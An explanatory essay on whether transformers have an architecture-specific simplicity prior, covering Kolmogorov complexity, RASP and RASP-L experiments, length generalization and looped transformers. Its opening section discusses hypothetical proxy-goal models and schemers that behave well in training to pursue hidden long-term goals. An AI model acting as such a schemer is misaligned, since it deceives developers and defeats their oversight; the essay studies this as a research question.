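# Is there a simplicity prior specific to transformers, and what goals would it favor?

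## What a simplicity prior is and why the choice of language matters

A simplicity prior is a learning method's tendency to favor simpler solutions over complicated ones that fit the data equally well. Researchers use the idea to explain why large neural networks usually give sensible answers on new inputs, even though they have enough adjustable numbers (weights) to memorize their training data. Since 2022 several researchers have suggested that the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, has its own simplicity prior. On this view, training tends to find procedures that are short when written in a programming language built from the transformer's operations. The suggestion matters for AI safety because some arguments about which objectives an AI system will end up pursuing depend on which objectives are simplest, and an objective's simplicity depends on the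 language used to describe it.

### Why the data cannot choose

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) illustrate the problem with a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. A learner must work out a rule that assigns to each whole number from 0 to 18 a number in the same range. It sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8, and 11 goes to 11. Most people would guess f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. But the rule f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after dividing by 19, fits the three cases just as well and sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion rules (19¹⁶) fit these cases, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the nineteen possible values. A learner that treats all the fitting rules as equally likely has therefore learned nothing about the cases it has not seen, and its chance of being right about 0 is still one in nineteen.

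Results of this type are called no-free-lunch theorems. They imply that any method that predicts better than chance must have an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Part of that bias can come from limits on what the method can express, but in large networks those limits contribute little. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) recounts that standard image classifiers can fit their training pictures almost perfectly even after experimenters replace the labels with random ones. The same networks could therefore have fit the real labels in a way that predicts new pictures badly. The rest of the bias must come from how training selects among the weight settings that fit. In linear regression with at least as many features as examples, mathematicians know exactly which solution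 is selected. Gradient descent, the usual procedure of adjusting the weights in small steps to reduce error, ends at the fitting solution whose weights are smallest overall, although nobody programmed it to do so. It is much less clear which solutions training selects in transformers.

Goals raise the same difficulty. Suppose developers reward a model for answers that human raters approve of. A model that aims to help users would earn high reward, but a model that aims for the raters' approval would too, most of the time. The second model would have a proxy goal, which earns high reward in training but differs from the goal the developers intended. A more worrying possibility is a schemer, or deceptively aligned model, which behaves well in training as a means to a different long-term goal. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) points out that schemers could have many different goals, since almost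 any sufficiently ambitious goal could give a model a reason to behave well for now. All these models would earn much the same reward in training.

### Program length as a measure of simplicity

The most general measure of simplicity counts the length of computer programs. Fix a general-purpose programming language and call the machine that runs it U. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program p that makes U produce x:

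K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrates the definition with the first ten billion digits of π. Encoding the digits one at a time by frequency takes about 40 billion bits, because they look evenly spread, but a short program that evaluates a formula for π produces the same digits. The definition also applies to functions, where complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes the function. No algorithm can calculate K(x) for every x, so numerical work has to rely on approximations.

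Ray Solomonoff turned this measure into a prior in 1964. If the machine is fed random bits, any particular program of k bits has probability 2⁻ᵏ of coming up, and the probability that the machine outputs x is the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over all the programs that produce x. (The sum stays finite as long as programs mark their own end, so that no valid program is the beginning of another.) Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so a difference of 20 bits corresponds to odds of about a million to one, as Hebbar notes in *How complex are myopic imitators*.

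Priors and code lengths are two ways of writing the same thing, and the principle of minimum description length (MDL) makes the connection explicit. It tells the learner to choose the hypothesis h that minimizes

−log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(data given h)

where α(h) is the prior weight of the hypothesis. The first term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and the second is the number needed to state the data with its help. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, apply this formula to transformers and observe that one may put any prior one likes on a network's weights. Whichever prior one picks fixes the description lengths, and with them the inductive bias of the objective.

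The equivalence also holds in reverse. Any prior becomes a simplicity prior if each hypothesis gets a codeword of about log₂(1/α) bits, where α is its prior probability, because the favored hypotheses then have the shortest descriptions in that code. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that "simplicity" threatens to become a catch-all term for any preference. The claim that transformers have a simplicity prior therefore has little content until someone specifies the language.

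### How much a change of language can matter

The standard reply is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The proof is to put an interpreter for language B, written in language A, in front of the shortest program for x in B. The result is a program in A that produces x and is longer than the original by the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x. The same construction works in reverse, so a string's complexity in Python and its complexity in Lisp, to use Bédard's example, can differ by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for long enough strings.

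Very small languages give a sense of how large the constant is in practice. Binary lambda calculus is a minimal language whose programs are strings of bits. Justine (2022), who wrote a virtual machine for it, reports that an interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, takes 232 bits. Megill, in *34-byte Universal Machine*, reports that a universal machine by the computer scientist John Tromp takes 272 bits, compared with 5,495 for the one Roger Penrose printed in *The Emperor's New Mind*. These are the lengths of particular interpreters, and the actual gap between two languages for a given object may be far smaller. Hutter, in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, argues that the constant is of reasonable size for reasonable machines. That seems fair when the object is a book or a large dataset, since 232 bits is a tiny fraction of a million bits of text.

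A goal may be a much smaller object. Suppose that in language A the goal "help the user" takes 50 bits to specify and the goal "get the rater's approval" takes 30. (The numbers are invented; nobody has measured such lengths.) With weights of 2⁻ᵏ, approval is favored by 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. Now suppose language B has a basic term for helpfulness but has to build approval out of other parts, so that helpfulness takes 30 bits and approval takes 50. Each length has changed by only 20 bits, but helpfulness is now favored by about a million to one. If the constant between the languages were 232 bits, the theorem would allow approval to take up to 262 bits in language B and helpfulness up to 282, so it would not determine which is shorter. The same problem is known from work on short strings. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) warns that different machines can give the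 strings different complexities and can even rank them differently.

More training data would not help in this example. In ordinary prediction, the choice of language matters less as data accumulates, because a poor language puts the right hypothesis at only a fixed initial disadvantage, while the evidence against wrong hypotheses keeps growing. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after training are the odds before training multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data. But when two goals produce the same behavior on every training example, that ratio is exactly one. However many examples there are, the odds stay at the value set by the prior, which depends on the language.

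Defenders of universal priors have a partial answer. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, concede that for a short sequence one can always find a machine that predicts whatever continuation one likes. They propose putting prior knowledge in front of the sequence, so that the whole is long and the choice of machine matters less. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly measure the length of a description relative to the information a learner already has. A reader who has never met *Hamlet* needs a long description of its text, but the words "Text of *Hamlet*" are enough for one who knows the play by heart. A network already trained on a large body of text is in a similar position, since its weights store much of what it has learned. A goal for such a network might need only a short pointer to a concept that is already there. Hebbar calculates the length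 of such pointers, assuming that the network stores its internal program compactly. In the simplest scheme, a concept that the program refers to half as often takes one more bit to name. Measuring length relative to what a network has learned narrows the choice of language considerably, but the answer then depends on facts about the particular network that can't be derived from a theorem.

There is also no agreed "natural" language to fall back on. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad choice of machine can drastically affect the behavior of AIXI, an idealized agent that plans with Solomonoff's weighting. Leike and Hutter also describe Markus Müller's attempt to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but the calculation required a stationary distribution, and none exists. One could instead require machines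 to have a short interpreter on some reference machine, but then one has to choose the reference machine. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the choice of language is itself part of the inductive bias. On that view, a claim about a network's simplicity prior is a claim about which language describes the network's behavior, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

### A language suited to transformers

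The transformer's design suggests a candidate for the language in which to measure simplicity. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. In the attention part, each position gathers information from other positions, giving more weight to those scored as more relevant to it. In language models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The feed-forward part then applies the same calculation to each position separately. After the last layer, the network produces a probability for each possible next token.

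A transformer has the same number of layers however long or hard the input is. It can compare a token with all the earlier ones in a single step, but in one pass it cannot repeat a loop as many times as a problem requires. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) points out that generating output can serve as an outer loop, because a language model produces one token at a time and each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass through the layers. A model that writes down intermediate steps can therefore compute for longer than one that must answer at once.

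So ordinary program length could be a poor guide to what is simple for a transformer. Reading a sequence from left to right while updating a running record takes a couple of lines in Python, but it is awkward or impossible to express in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. *Thinking Like Transformers*, by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, introduced a language that respects these constraints, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Its basic operations correspond to attention and feed-forward computation.

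In 2022 Vivek Hebbar proposed in a short post on the Alignment Forum that program length in RASP may be a good approximation to the inductive bias of transformers. The post offered no experiment. Hebbar reasoned that any RASP program translates straightforwardly into a transformer, so a short program should correspond to something the network can represent easily. Hebbar wanted to use this measure to judge whether a system that merely imitates people, without regard to consequences, is simpler than a deceptively aligned competitor. The longer analysis in *How complex are myopic imitators* used program length in an idealized language instead, but Hebbar was "quite confident" that its assumptions did not hold for the deep learning systems of the time, which seemed to consist more of circuits and interpolation than of compact programs.

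Training may also fail to find a short program that a transformer can represent, even when the training objective favors it. Shaw and colleagues proved that transformers with enough layers and a long enough input can emulate a general-purpose computer, and that a suitable prior over their weights gives description lengths with guarantees like those of Kolmogorov complexity. So the architecture doesn't rule out a bias toward programs that are short in an ordinary general-purpose language, even if emulating a step-by-step machine wastes the transformer's capacity for parallel work. They then built a trainable objective based on this result and tested it on an algorithmic task. The objective gave a good score to a simple solution they had built by hand, which generalized well, but standard training methods starting from random weights failed to find such a solution.

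### Three claims that need separate evidence

Hebbar's proposal and its intended use involve several claims, the least demanding of which is that transformers favor simple functions by some reasonable general measure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence for this claim. In its experiments, language models were more likely to generate low-complexity sequences, even when the models were untrained and had random weights. But we would expect this result whether the correct measure were length in RASP or length in Python, so it doesn't establish which language is right.

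A bolder claim is that the right measure of simplicity is specific to the architecture. Zhou and colleagues make this claim, describing their measure, based on a restricted form of RASP, as "tailor-made for the Transformer architecture". Testing the claim requires tasks on which candidate measures give different results, such as a task that has a short program in Python but only a long one in RASP. It also requires training other kinds of network on the same tasks, such as recurrent networks, which, unlike transformers, carry a running record from one token to the next. If the same tasks were easy and hard for recurrent networks, the bias would not be specific to transformers, even if RASP described it well.

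Arguments about AI risk need the claim that we can learn something about goals from the measure, and this doesn't follow from either of the other claims. A task such as sorting a list has a definite correct output, and one can write the program and count its lines. Whatever corresponds to a goal in a large language model is presumably a small part of a very large computation. RASP describes operations on sequences of tokens, and it is not obvious that "help the user" has a meaningful length in such a language. Even if it does, the differences between goals have to be big enough to matter. Carlsmith, who examines the argument that schemers could have simpler goals than other models, thinks the benefits of that simplicity are "quite small". The weighting by 2⁻ᵏ also assumes that training works like a random draw from all the programs that fit, with shorter ones more likely. Hebbar adopts that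 assumption for the sake of analysis but allows that real training may be strongly path-dependent. If a network settles early on a goal that earns reward, and later training only refines it, the order in which the network learned things could matter more than the length of any description.

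## Short RASP programs as a predictor of what transformers learn

Hebbar's suggestion was not based on experiments. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers on simple tasks and tested whether the tasks they learned properly were the ones that short programs could solve. The programs were written in a version of RASP.

### How a RASP program works

A RASP program turns a sequence of tokens into another sequence of the same length. It starts with the tokens and their positions (0, 1, 2 and so on), and Weiss and colleagues gave it two ways to make new sequences from these.

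Elementwise operations work on each position separately. For example, adding 1 to the positions of the word "hi" turns [0, 1] into [1, 2]. These operations correspond to a transformer's feed-forward layers.

Two operations, select and aggregate, move information between positions and together correspond to attention. Select takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison such as "equals" or "less than". Each position selects every position whose key passes the comparison with its own query. Aggregate then takes a sequence of values and gives each position the average of the values at the positions it selected. If a position selected only one position, it receives a copy of that position's value.

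A program that reverses a word takes two lines:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On the input "hey", the keys are the positions [0, 1, 2]. The length is 3, so the queries are [2, 1, 0]. Position 0 has the query 2, so it selects position 2, which holds "y". Position 1 selects itself, and position 2 selects position 0, which holds "h". Aggregate copies the selected letters, and the output is "yeh". The program also has to compute the length, because a transformer doesn't receive it as an input. It takes a sequence with a 1 at position 0 and zeros elsewhere, and averages it over the whole word. For "hey" the average is 1/3, and its inverse, 3, is the length.

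Another operation counts how many positions each position selects. If each position selects every position with the same letter, including itself, the input "hello" gives [1, 1, 2, 2, 1].

Like a transformer, RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, so you can tell from a program how large a transformer it needs. Each aggregation becomes an attention head, which carries out one pattern of selection and must be in a later layer than everything it depends on. Reversing a word therefore takes two layers, one to find its length and one to flip it.

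Weiss and colleagues tested these predicted sizes by training transformers. On reversal, networks of the predicted size averaged 99.9% accuracy, while networks with one layer fewer averaged 23.1%. On a harder counting task, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 40.5% with one layer fewer. Sorting was the main exception. The researchers' program needed two layers, but networks with one layer still reached 99.0%. These networks appeared to take advantage of the small alphabet by counting how often each token occurred and working out the sorted order from the counts.

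### The restrictions of RASP-L

RASP describes what a transformer can represent, including much that it is unlikely to learn. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a narrower language, RASP-L (the L stands for "learnable"). Like a language model, a RASP-L program cannot access later positions, and the last item of its output is its prediction for the next token.

RASP allows arbitrarily complicated calculations on real numbers at a single position. RASP-L restricts ordinary values to 256 possible integers, so a feed-forward layer can memorize any function from one value to another as a short lookup table. This restriction also rules out calculations that only work with unlimited precision.

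The other main restriction is on arithmetic with positions. A RASP-L program can check which of two positions comes first and step to the next or previous one, but it can't add two positions or divide one by two, because the same weights have to work at every length. A transformer usually learns a code for each position, and codes that support halving among 20 positions may not support it among 50. The program for reversing "hey" breaks this restriction because it subtracts a position from the length.

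Zhou and colleagues apply the same rule to counts as to positions, because a program that counts all the positions up to the current one has in effect computed the position's number and could use it for the forbidden arithmetic. They also rule out comparing the results of two different counts.

The one feature they added lets aggregation take the minimum or maximum of the selected values as well as the average. With it, a one-line program can sort by outputting the smallest token in the context that is larger than the current one. Given 4, 12, 3, 7, a network that has just written 3 will write 4, then 7, then 12.

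### The toy model and the conjecture

Zhou and colleagues made two proposals. The stronger one, which they call a toy model, is that on symbolic tasks transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set. They named it the "RASP MDL Principle", after minimum description length. It is a simplicity prior in the full sense because it predicts which of the fitting solutions training will select. In the version they published in 2024, they added the qualification that the model applies only if a fitting program exists.

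The weaker proposal, called the RASP-Generalization Conjecture, is about length generalization, or correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. It says that a transformer trained until it has nearly mastered its training data is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

- Realizability: a single transformer can compute the correct next token for inputs of every length.
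- Simplicity: a RASP-L program can express that computation.
- Diversity: the training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program matches the task in training and departs from it elsewhere.

Realizability is a demanding condition, since some computations grow too fast with input length for any transformer to perform. But writing a RASP-L program for a task guarantees that the task meets it, so in practice the experimental results depend on the other two conditions.

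Zhou and colleagues call the conjecture "phenomenological", meaning that it predicts on which tasks networks will generalize to longer inputs, not that the trained weights will resemble a compiled RASP-L program. They consider the toy model a plausible explanation of the conjecture and leave testing that model to others. The experiments test the conjecture and support the toy model only indirectly, which limits the evidence they provide about a simplicity prior.

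### Tasks with and without a known program

The experiments used ordinary decoder-only transformers, the type behind most language models, trained from scratch. Most had six layers. The lengths of the training examples were spread evenly from 1 to a maximum, which the researchers varied. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right. For most tasks, the reported result is the median of 20 training runs.

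| Task | Example | Short RASP-L program known? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 2, 5 → 2 3 4 5 | Yes | Trained up to length 50, nearly perfect at 100 |
| Mode (most frequent token) | a b b c b a c b → b | Yes | Perfect at 10 or more tokens beyond training |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | a c d b → a c d b | Yes | Trained up to 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort | 4 12 3 7 → 3 4 7 12 | Yes | Trained up to 35 or more, strong at 50 |
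| Addition | 54 + 37 → 91 | No | No better than chance at 5 or more tokens beyond training |
| Parity (is the number of 1s even?) | 0 0 1 1 0 → even | No | No better than chance at 5 or more tokens beyond training |
| Copy, only two different tokens | a a b a → a a b a | No | Fails |

The two copying tasks best show why the choice of language matters. The same one-line Python program solves both, so ordinary program length gives no reason to expect different results. In RASP-L, the tasks differ a great deal. When no token repeats, a network can find the earlier occurrence of the token it has just written and output the token that followed it. Interpretability researchers have found this mechanism, called an induction head, in many trained transformers. When there are only two distinct tokens, each has many earlier occurrences, so the network has to track its exact position in the sequence,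 which requires the arithmetic on positions that RASP-L forbids.

Parity is short in Python too, but its program needs a loop to flip a running answer at every 1. A transformer answering in one pass could instead add up all the bits and check whether the total is even. But if a network has only been trained on totals up to 40, there is no reason to expect it to handle larger ones correctly. Carrying makes addition difficult in a similar way. The first digit of the answer can depend on a carry that starts at the last digit, but the network has to write the first digit first. The network also has to find the matching digits of the two numbers, which again takes arithmetic on positions.

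Generalization depended on the training data as well as the program. Networks trained on counting sequences all of one length did not generalize at all, presumably because a program that stops after a fixed number of steps fits such data. Performance on the mode task depended less on the training data. Even networks trained on sequences of at most 10 tokens had a median accuracy of 50% at length 60.

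Zhou and colleagues also looked for signs that networks trained to count had learned the program itself. They gave the networks a starting prompt followed by random numbers, a kind of sequence that would never have appeared in training. A network that had only learned the statistics of its training data should have failed here, but the networks almost always predicted the previous number plus one, as the program does. Their errors were mostly about when to stop, and these probably explain the failures at long lengths. This is suggestive evidence for the toy model, though it comes only from behavior on one very simple task.

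### Changing the task to change the program

The seven tasks differ in many ways, so comparing them leaves room for other explanations. Zhou and colleagues therefore changed the format of the same tasks to make their programs shorter or longer.

For addition, they put a marker in front of each digit, so that 54 + 37 becomes a5 b4 + a3 b7. These "index hints" let the network find matching digits by looking for the same marker, much as an induction head does. They also tried writing the answer backward, as b1 a9, so that the network starts with the last digit and can work out each carry from the digit it has just written. With the hints, addition in the usual order also has a RASP-L program, but it is much longer because it has to follow the whole chain of carries before producing the first digit.

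With hints, networks using either format generalized on pairs of random numbers, which rarely need long chains of carries. The formats differed on sums such as 381 + 619 = 1000, where the carry runs through every digit. On 50-digit sums of this kind, most networks that wrote the answer backward were perfect once the training length exceeded 40 digits, while networks that wrote it in the usual order did not generalize at all.

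The conjecture suggests a remedy for that failure. Few random sums contain long carries, so a shorter program that looks only a few digits ahead would fit nearly all of them. Zhou and colleagues changed the training data so that every length of carry chain was equally common, which they call balanced carry sampling. Networks that wrote the answer in the usual order then generalized even on the hardest sums. They report that these were the first transformers trained from scratch to show strong length generalization on decimal addition.

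For parity, Zhou and colleagues let the network write its running answer in a scratchpad. Given a0 b0 c1 d1 e0, it writes + c − d +, where + means even and − means odd. It starts at even, switches to odd at the 1 marked c, and switches back at the 1 marked d. Each token now requires only one step of the loop. Some networks trained on up to 30 bits were perfect at 50 bits, and in the published version they report that all the networks were perfect at 50 bits once the training length reached 45. With a different scratchpad, the network wrote the last digit of the total number of 1s and then the answer. It showed no significant generalization at 50 bits and learned more slowly, although its outputs were much shorter.

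Surprisingly, networks did worse at finding the most frequent token, a task called mode, when Zhou and colleagues trained them to write the count of each token before the answer. For a b b c b a c b, the network had to write 2a 2c 4b and then the answer, b. The counts give the network more guidance than the answer alone, but writing them requires a longer RASP-L program, because the network must convert counts it could otherwise compare internally into written numbers and sort them. Performance at longer lengths was significantly worse, even when the researchers scored only the final answer. They got a similar result when the network listed the counts in the order the tokens appeared, which requires no sorting.

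These interventions are better evidence than the original list of tasks, but some add more than others. Nayoung Lee and colleagues had already reported that transformers learn addition more easily with the digits reversed, so here the conjecture explains a known result. The scratchpad for parity could have helped only because it supplied intermediate answers, but the scratchpad for mode also supplied them and hurt performance, which counts against that explanation.

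### The AND test

Other researchers had proposed different measures of simplicity for transformers. One, from work by Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues in 2023, is the degree of a polynomial. On this theory a network given yes-or-no inputs learns the lowest-degree polynomial that fits its training data. (A later section covers a related measure, sensitivity.)

Zhou and colleagues devised a case where the two measures lead to different predictions. The task was to compute the AND of 20 bits, which is 1 if all of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Half of the training inputs were all 1s, and the other half had a single 0 among the first 15 bits. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so nothing in the training data showed whether they mattered. In the test, the single 0 was always among those last five.

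A polynomial of degree one is enough to fit the training data:

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₅ − 14

The polynomial equals 1 when the first 15 bits are all 1, and 0 when any of them is 0. It doesn't include the last five bits, and adding them would make it more complicated by this theory's measure. A network that learned this polynomial would answer 1 to every test input and get half of them wrong. But in RASP-L, AND is a single line that searches the input for a 0, and restricting the search to the first 15 bits would take extra code. The trained transformer got 100% of the test inputs right.

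The result shows that polynomial degree can give the wrong prediction in at least one setting. Zhou and colleagues claim no more than that, and they add that neither theory is meant to apply everywhere. But the result isn't evidence for using RASP-L over an ordinary programming language. In Python, the whole-input version is `all(x)` and the restricted version is `all(x[:15])`, so plain program length also gives the right answer. Copying and parity are better evidence on whether RASP-L predicts more accurately than an ordinary language.

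### How well program length measures simplicity

When Zhou and colleagues say a task has no short program, they usually mean that they could not write one. A program written by a person only sets an upper limit on how complicated a task is, and training may find something simpler, as the sorting networks of Weiss and colleagues show. The reasoning also risks being circular, because a researcher who knows that transformers fail at a task may stop looking for a short program after a few failed attempts, but would search longer if they knew that transformers succeed.

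Zhou and colleagues think that searching for the shortest RASP-L program by computer is probably intractable, for reasons like those that make Kolmogorov complexity uncomputable. As a result, nobody has tested the toy model directly by finding the shortest RASP-L program that fits a training set and comparing it with what the network learned.

The diversity condition has the same problem. If a network fails on a task that has a short program, a defender of the conjecture can always say that the network learned an even shorter program that fit the training data. Sometimes this explanation is plausible and leads to a fix, as with carrying. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say in advance how varied the data must be, or how far a network will generalize. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that this uncertainty is partly unavoidable, because no computable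 formula gives the necessary length of the training inputs in general.

Even for a known program, length is a rough measure. Several lines of RASP-L can sometimes fit into one transformer layer. A line may also call another RASP-L program, so the number of lines depends on which functions are in the library. Copying a sequence with no repeated tokens takes several lines, or just one if the library includes a function for induction heads. This is a small version of the earlier problem about the choice of language. The conjecture avoids part of it by asking only whether a program exists in RASP-L, but then it needs a precise rule for which programs count as RASP-L. Zhou and colleagues concede that some of their restrictions may seem contrived. Their published program for a two-token version of mode compares two separate counts, which their stated rules don't allow.

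Some factors that affect learning don't appear in the RASP program. The networks in the main experiments learned a separate embedding for each position. When Zhou and colleagues instead used rotary embeddings, a popular alternative that represents positions as rotations, length generalization was worse across the tasks they tried, even though the programs were the same.

RASP-L also fits some kinds of computation badly. Transformers can learn to fit a line to numerical examples in their input, which involves multiplying large arrays of numbers with fractional parts. Such an algorithm may be natural for a transformer but have no efficient RASP-L program. RASP-L programs have a single definite output, while a language model gives probabilities for many possible next tokens. Weiss and colleagues said from the start that they did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP.

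Later researchers dealt with some of these problems by moving to C-RASP, a formally defined relative of RASP based on counting. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) describes it as the standard formalism for this type of transformer. For the large family of tasks that a machine with a fixed number of states can perform, *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether a C-RASP program exists. Researchers therefore no longer have to infer that a task has no program from their failure to find one. In the paper's experiments, transformers generalized reliably to longer inputs on tasks with a program, and accuracy on the others collapsed soon after inputs exceeded the training length. But the procedure only decides whether a program exists, while the toy model is about which program is shortest.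 The next section covers the proofs.

### Does a short program make a task easy to learn?

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, doubt that short RASP programs predict what transformers learn. They accept that a small transformer might happen to learn a short RASP program. But they argue that a large one with random starting weights will mix many computations chaotically. Training can single out the right computation only if strengthening it slightly already reduces the error. Training therefore has no signal to guide it toward a short program that brings no benefit until every part is in place.

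Their alternative measure, the globality degree, captures how much of the input one has to look at before getting any clue to the answer. Let X be an input of n tokens and Y the correct answer. The globality degree is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

I(X[S], H(X); Y) ≥ 1/nᶜ

for some constant c. Here X[S] is the tokens at those positions and H(X) is the number of times each token occurs in the whole input. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells us about another. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary transformers can efficiently start to learn a task only if k stays constant as the inputs get longer.

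In their main example, a transformer must say whether two points in a network are connected. The input lists the connections among 2n points, which form either one cycle or two separate cycles of n points each. Any n − 1 of the connections look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7, and the difficulty also grew steeply with n for transformers with 25 and 85 million parameters. For a variant of the task, Abbe and colleagues proved that a broad class of transformers trained by gradient descent can't do even slightly better than guessing as n grows.

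The cycle puzzle has no obvious short RASP program, so it isn't a direct counterexample to the idea that short programs are easy to learn. Computing the parity of only the first half of the bits comes closer. The original RASP can do this in a few lines, by marking the positions in the first half that hold a 1, counting them and checking whether the count is even. But nobody can get any clue to the answer without seeing every bit in that half, so the globality degree is n/2. Abbe and colleagues cite proofs that standard networks can't learn parities of this kind efficiently under the usual assumptions about training. So a short RASP program doesn't guarantee that a task is learnable. RASP-L avoids this counterexample because it forbids both halving a position and testing whether an unlimited count is even. Its value as a predictor therefore depends heavily on its restrictions, which came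 from experience of what transformers learn rather than from the architecture alone.

The two approaches also seem to conflict on parity over the whole input, which has no known RASP-L program but has a low globality degree, because the number of 1s determines the answer. Abbe and colleagues expect that some transformers could learn it by averaging all the bits and memorizing the answer for each of the n + 1 possible totals. This is compatible with the failures that Zhou and colleagues observed at longer lengths, since a memorized table has no entries for totals above n. A measure of how easily a network learns its training task can thus differ from a measure of which solution it learns, and a simplicity prior for transformers would have to account for both.

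Abbe and colleagues found something similar with scratchpads. A transformer that writes out each point along the path learns the cycle puzzle easily, but it failed when every training path had 6 steps and every test path had 12. A short program exists, since each step is a simple lookup. The transformer probably failed because the number of steps in training was constant, as with networks that learned to count from sequences of a single length. The researchers then tried an "inductive" scratchpad, which hides all the earlier steps except the latest, so that the network has to apply the same rule each time. With it, the transformer generalized to longer paths. The method also generalized from 30 bits to as many as 55 on parity, and from 10 digits to 18 on addition, or from 4 to 26 with a less natural input format.

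### Transformers with loops

The failures on parity, addition and copying occurred in transformers with a fixed number of layers, a limit that later designs removed. A looped transformer passes its output through the same block of layers repeatedly, and can do so more times for longer inputs. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du et al., 2024) extended RASP-L to match. In the extended version, n-RASP-L, a program can repeat one RASP-L step a number of times that depends on the input length n, with some preparation before and cleanup after. Parity then has a simple program that repeats one step n times, shifting the sequence by one place and updating the running answer. Copying takes n shifts, and adding two binary numbers takes n + 1 rounds of adding and carrying.

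Fan and colleagues trained looped transformers on inputs of fewer than 20 symbols, without index hints or scratchpads. The networks were nearly perfect on parity at more than 40 bits. They were also almost perfect on copying with repeats and on binary addition at 10 symbols beyond the training length, where ordinary transformers failed. They outperformed both ordinary transformers with as many layers as the looped ones used in training and transformers that always looped 20 times. However, the training data had to state how many loops each example required, and the networks produced the whole answer at once instead of token by token.

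The tasks that were hard in 2023 were hard for a particular transformer design, so facts about RASP-L programs may not hold for transformers in general. Once researchers added loops to the design, tasks whose programs need loops became learnable. This is roughly what we would expect if the simplicity prior depends on the architecture.

Loops alone are not enough, however. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) tested standard looped transformers on three tasks with nested brackets, training them on expressions nested one or two levels deep. With learned position codes, accuracy was at least 98% at depth two but between 10% and 55% at depth three, even though the researchers gave the networks each expression's depth. The failure may again be due to too little diversity in the training data, which had only two levels of nesting. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026)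 reports near-perfect results on parity for 1 to 40 bits, the range used in training, and the network needed more loops to make confident predictions on longer inputs.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examined the internal computation of two kinds of looped transformer, trained on tasks that apply a series of operations to a starting value, such as following a chain of relations from one entity to another. Training used inputs of up to 12 tokens and supervised only the final answer. In the type that Fan and colleagues had introduced, one fixed position stored the current entity while attention moved along the chain, one relation per loop. The researchers could read off the correct intermediate entity at every step, even on inputs of 15 tokens. When they replaced the stored entity with one from a different example, the network usually applied the next relation to the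 replacement. The other type passed intermediate results from each position in the sequence to the next.

So networks with different loop designs learned different procedures for the same task, and kept using them on inputs longer than those in training. To predict which procedure a network learns, a measure of simplicity would have to be specific to its design. Liang and colleagues also found that on some tasks the networks reached correct answers on longer inputs by exploiting shortcuts in the task, without consistently representing the intermediate steps. The toy model relies on inferring a particular program from good length generalization, and this finding weakens that inference. Looking inside the network is more reliable, and later sections describe attempts to recover whole programs from trained transformers.

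*Looped World Models* (2026) describes Ouro, a family of looped language models that were trained on text, then instructions, then human feedback, and matched ordinary models two to three times their size. For such models, RASP-L would overstate the complexity of any procedure that repeats one simple step many times.

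## What has been proved about length generalization

Nobody had proved Zhou and colleagues' conjecture that transformers generalize on tasks with RASP-L programs, and the rules of RASP-L were too loose for anyone to prove that a task has no program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), written with two of the conjecture's original proposers, made substantial progress on both problems. It defines an idealized procedure for choosing a transformer and proves on which tasks the procedure leads to correct answers on longer inputs. The procedure favors simple transformers by definition, so the proof shows what would follow from one kind of simplicity prior, but not whether ordinary training has that prior.

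### C-RASP

The proofs use C-RASP, a language that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024 and Huang and colleagues extended. As in RASP, each line of a program produces one value for every position in the input. The value is either true or false, or a whole number, and the main operation counts how many positions so far meet a condition. This program checks whether a string of a's and b's contains an a directly followed by a b:

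```
prev_a(i)   = number of positions j with j = i - 1 that hold an a
after_a(i)  = prev_a(i) >= 1
ab_here(i)  = (position i holds a b) and after_a(i)
ab_count(i) = number of positions j <= i where ab_here(j) is true
answer(i)   = ab_count(i) >= 1
```

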